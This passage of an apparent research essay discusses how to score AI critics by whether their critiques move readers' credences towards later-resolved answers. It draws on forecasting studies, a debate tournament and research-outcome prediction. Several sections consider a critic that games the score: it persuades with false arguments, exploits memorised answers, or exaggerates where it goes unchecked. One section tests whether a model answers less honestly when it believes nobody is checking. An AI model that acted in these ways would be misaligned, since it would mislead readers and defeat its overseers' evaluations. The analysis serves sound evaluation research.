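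Averaging over many questions removes this kind of luck when a critic's bad arguments point towards the truth about as often as away from it. It doesn't help when a critic reliably predicts which claims will fail but can't explain why, or gives a simpler, false explanation because it persuades more people. Such a critic would earn its high score by leaving readers better informed about the answers, but they would also believe its bad arguments and might apply them to the next proposal.

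Registering the critic's reasons along with its conclusion can expose some of these cases. For the alignment proposal, a second question could be whether the trained model answers less honestly when told that nobody is checking than when told that somebody is. If the model fails the main test but behaves the same in both conditions, the critic was right about the result but wrong about the cause. Readers would give credences on both questions, and the critic would receive a score gain for each. Many reasons, especially those that rest on intuition, can't be turned into a question like this.

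A good critique can also score badly because the researcher acted on it. If she repairs her method in response to the objection and then passes the test, the drop to 0.40 looks like a mistake. The registered claim should therefore specify the version of the method that the critic saw.

Cancelled tests are a more serious problem. If a funder drops every proposal that a critic attacks convincingly, those proposals are never tested, and the critic's record will contain only the attacks that failed to convince. Testing a random few of the rejected proposals would correct for this, at some expense.

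### Control readers and rival critiques

Score gains should be compared with a control group, just as raw shifts are. Suppose discouraging news arrives between the two questions and moves the control readers from 0.70 to 0.60. If the claim proves false, they gain 0.13 without reading the critique, so the critic should get credit for only 0.20 of the critique readers' 0.33 gain. If the claim proves true, the control readers lose 0.07, and the critic is responsible for the other 0.20 of the critique readers' loss. Subtracting the control group's change has the same effect as moving the starting point from 0.70 to 0.60, which moves the break-even point from 0.55 to 0.50.

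Another control group could read only a sentence about how often such claims fail, since that alone can correct readers who are too optimistic. If 45% of the claims are true and the sentence lowers readers' probability from 0.70 to 0.50, the average Brier gain is 0.06, the same as for the critique that lowered it to 0.40.

However, when every claim starts at 0.70 and 45% are true, a critic that lowers them all to the same number gains at most 0.0625 on average. Suppose instead that a critic's readers fall to 0.30 on the false claims and only to 0.60 on the true ones. Their mean gain is 0.19, and about 14 questions would put it two standard errors above that limit. Identifying a critic that can tell true claims from false ones therefore takes far fewer questions than the earlier figure of 100 suggests.

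A study can compare critics on the same claims by collecting several critiques of each question and showing each reader one at random. This is fairer than comparing averages from different questions, but it can still take a lot of data. Suppose 45% of the claims are true, and one critic moves readers from 0.70 to 0.40 while another moves them from 0.70 to 0.60. Both critics help, with mean gains of 0.06 and 0.04, but the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 400 questions. If the second critic instead moves readers up to 0.80, 44 questions are enough.

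When readers see several critiques together, the study also has to divide the credit. In one of Conitzer's examples, two people hold the same piece of information and a third holds a different one. Either piece alone would put a true claim at 0.70, and both together would put it at 0.90. If readers start at 0.50, there are three ways to share out the Brier gain:

| | First person | Second person, same information | Third person, different information | Total |
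|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paid as if alone | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Each paid for what they add, in this order | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average over all orders | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.107 | 0.24 |

The first method gives out twice as much credit as readers gained, because it counts the same information twice. The last method is the Shapley value again, but it now divides a gain in score instead of a shift in opinion. Applied to critics, it would reward finding an objection that the others missed, if that objection moved readers towards what turned out to be the answer.

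## What has checking against resolved questions shown so far?

No well-known study has yet checked experts' reactions to particular critiques against answers that became known later, though a small or obscure one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from people who made forecasts with an AI assistant, a tournament whose first questions now have answers, and attempts to predict the results of AI experiments.

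### An assistant told to reason badly

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analyzed forecasts that 991 members of the public made on November 21, 2023. The six questions asked for numbers that nobody could know until late December, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model with instructions that encouraged overconfidence and neglect of base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group could consult an older, weaker model that was instructed not to forecast.

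When the researchers asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the biased one was further from the truth on all six questions. It put the number of sea arrivals at almost six times the true figure, while the good one was 20% too high. Yet people with the biased assistant made smaller errors than the control group, and did about as well as people with the good one. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better:

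| | Average person, all questions | Average person, without Bitcoin question | Group median, all questions | Group median, without Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The Bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, which some people may have confused with Bitcoin's price in dollars. Users of the biased assistant gave much larger numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced the average error by 0.27 and the biased one by 0.19, so even the biased assistant gave about 70% of the good one's benefit. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

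Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a question with a model that will reason about numbers may help by itself. The biased assistant's estimate of the number of commercial flights in operation may also have helped, even though it was 46% too high, because someone with no idea of the number can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But users of the biased assistant had smaller errors on that question than users of the good one, whose estimate was only 4% too low, so users can't all have been copying their assistant's figure.

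A positive score gain therefore doesn't show that a critique's argument was good, because even a poor argument can make a reader think again or correct a gross misunderstanding. But the experiment doesn't show that argument quality is irrelevant. Nobody graded the assistants' arguments, and a capable model with bad instructions may still have supplied plenty of correct information. The experiment also used only six questions, and having 991 participants doesn't make up for that. A study of critiques would need placebo critiques as detailed as the real ones.

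Alignment researchers presumably have fewer gross misunderstandings to correct than people guessing at Bitcoin's hash rate. In this experiment, better forecasters benefited about as much as worse ones, but the researchers measured skill with only three short questions.

The last column of the table is more worrying for expert panels. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast, from 0.15 to 0.28. This is also an after-the-fact analysis, but a plausible explanation is that a median cancels out many mistakes when people make different ones, but not a mistake they all picked up from the same source. If a whole panel reads the same misleading critique, each expert might become slightly more accurate while the panel's combined judgement gets worse.

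### Separating the argument from the number

Participants in that experiment made only one forecast per question, so nobody can calculate how far the advice moved them. Later designs record a forecast before and after the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers, who make a forecast from a task card, receive advice and then submit a final forecast. The advice appears to come from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. One part of the experiment compares the company AI's ordinary advice with advice adjusted to counteract the other source. Researchers can grade each revision in this format, but it tests how people use a recommendation, which may come without an argument.

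*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses language models as forecasters. Each model reads the reasoning of two others, considers whether that reasoning is convincing and what its own overlooked, and then gives a new probability, with instructions not to feel obliged to change its forecast. This is close to reading a critique, except that each model also sees the others' probabilities, which can improve its score even without the reasoning.

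Suppose three forecasters give a claim probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and all three move to the average, 0.60. Their Brier scores improve by 0.06 on average, whether the claim proves true or false. In general, when forecasters all move to their average, the mean improvement equals the variance of their original forecasts. They would improve this much even if every argument they read was worthless, so the experiment needs a condition in which forecasters see only one another's forecasts.

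People who copy an accurate assistant's probability will usually score well, however poor its explanation is, and this matters more as AI forecasts improve. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In the latest spring results, the lead was 1.25 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.247).

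### Did four months of debate make anyone more accurate?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded forecasts before and after debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on 38 of its questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute now counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because it counts each part of the tournament's 59 questions separately.

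*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, compares groups of forecasters but not their forecasts before and after the debates, so it doesn't show whether the debates changed their accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. If that was also true of the short-range questions, persuasion between the groups can't have made their forecasts much more or less accurate.

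The resolved questions show that adopting the experts' forecasts would have made superforecasters more accurate on AI but less accurate on the cost of hydrogen. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. A superforecaster who had moved from 9.7% to 24.6% would have improved their Brier score by about 0.25. On climate technology, however, the experts' forecasts were further from the truth. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

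Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a critic might have achieved a respectable score gain by predicting no change every time. The median of the participants' forecasts did much better than a typical individual's. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak. It didn't beat the trend rule.

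People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so a good record on questions that resolve by 2025 helps little in deciding whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

The alignment researcher's question is closer to predicting an experiment than to predicting the price of hydrogen. Replication markets are an established way to do this. People bet on whether an independent team will get the same result when it repeats a published experiment. Researchers could publish a critique of the finding while the market is open and watch how the market price moves. The replication would later show whether the price had moved in the right direction. Traders may also react to other news, so some findings should get no critique, for comparison.

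In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had people and models predict which of two research ideas would work better, so guessing would be right half the time. Their system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool that retrieves papers, was right 64.4% of the time on ideas in natural language processing and beat human experts there by a large margin. The researchers recruited 25 experts and looked at both their majority vote and the best individual on each topic.

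An accuracy of 64.4% is still modest. If two ideas seem equally promising, the system's prediction makes the odds about 1.8 to 1 in favor of its choice. But the comparison suggests that an expert's initial credence in an untested method may be less accurate than her experience implies, which gives a good critique more room to improve it.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this kind of prediction matched or beat leading general-purpose ones. Its outcomes come from public leaderboards and cover only natural language processing. Nobody in either study changed a forecast after reading a critique. Both papers propose using their predictors as reward models for AI systems that generate ideas. A developer could also reward a critic whenever its readers move towards the predictor's answer, instead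 of waiting years for the outcome. But if the predictor is wrong about a third of the time, the critic could often earn rewards by moving readers towards wrong answers.

### Slow answers, disputed answers and leaked answers

About three years after the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The next group resolves in 2030, by which time developers would probably have replaced an AI critic several times. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

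One alternative is to score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, without waiting for questions to resolve. Schoenegger and colleagues did this as part of their skill test. But a critic trained on such a score would learn what a panel believes, and the score wouldn't show whether the panel was right.

Some questions also have clear resolution rules that are only loosely connected to what people want to know. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. Almost anyone could check the answer, but someone who disagrees with Bostrom about AGI could predict his statement correctly and still not accept it as evidence of whether AGI exists.

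Testing on questions that have already resolved avoids the wait, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Suppose a critic remembers the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It will argue for the right side 65% of the time, even though it can't judge open questions. Its arguments might look ordinary, because it can choose the side first and find reasons afterwards. A search tool can cause the same problem if it retrieves pages written after the event.

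Schoenegger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about future events. The research-prediction system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, almost as often as in the comparison with experts, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success. A critic and its readers need a similar test, because the readers may also have heard how an old experiment turned out.

Selection is harder to fix. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament organizers write specific, time-bound and verifiable questions, which don't represent the messiness of real situations. Leaderboards probably have a selection problem too, since researchers have little reason to submit an idea that failed early. A critic could do very well on resolved questions and still be poor at the vague, long-range ones people most want its help with.

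### What remains after the checkable parts

Researchers can break a conceptual question into parts and score forecasts on the parts that will have answers. Suppose the alignment researcher's 0.70 is her credence that the proposal will work on much more capable models. She thinks the registered test has a 0.80 chance of succeeding by 2028. Her credence in the proposal will rise to 0.80 if the test succeeds and fall to 0.30 if it fails. Weighting these two credences by the chance of each result gives her current credence, 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.70.

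After reading the objection, she gives the test a 0.50 chance of success. If nothing else had changed, her credence in the proposal would now be 0.55. It fell to 0.40 because she also decided that the test would be weaker evidence than she had thought, so that success would leave her at 0.60 and failure at 0.20. By the end of 2028, we can use the result to score her move from 0.80 to 0.50 on the test, but not her new view of what the test shows about future models, which accounts for about half of the total drop in her credence in the proposal.

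A result may not bring the two sides together either. Suppose a skeptic gives the proposal a probability of 0.20 and the test a 0.80 chance of success, but success would raise his probability for the proposal only to 0.22 and failure would lower it only to 0.12. Before the objection, the gap between him and the researcher was 0.50. Success would widen it to 0.58 and failure would narrow it to 0.18, so the expected gap is still 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.50. Under the conservation rule, the expected gap stays the same whenever two people agree on how likely a result is and no result would reverse which of them is more confident. Researchers who want to narrow such a dispute should therefore look for parts of it on which the two sides predict different results. The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions in its project with skeptics and concerned experts, and even the best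 of them narrowed the typical gap only slightly.

So the objection that the central dispute remains unsettled is largely right. The tournament's results also support it, since participants who forecast the near-term questions well still disagreed about the long-term risks. But the organizers didn't choose those 38 questions for their bearing on such disputes, and better-chosen ones might be more informative. Scoring the parts of a critique can also expose a critic whose stated reasons repeatedly turn out to be wrong, even if nobody can yet grade the critic's conclusion.

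It therefore makes sense to report the checkable and uncheckable parts of a shift separately. If developers reward a critic only for the checkable part, it has no reason to be careful about the rest. For example, it could predict the test result accurately but exaggerate what the result implies for future models.
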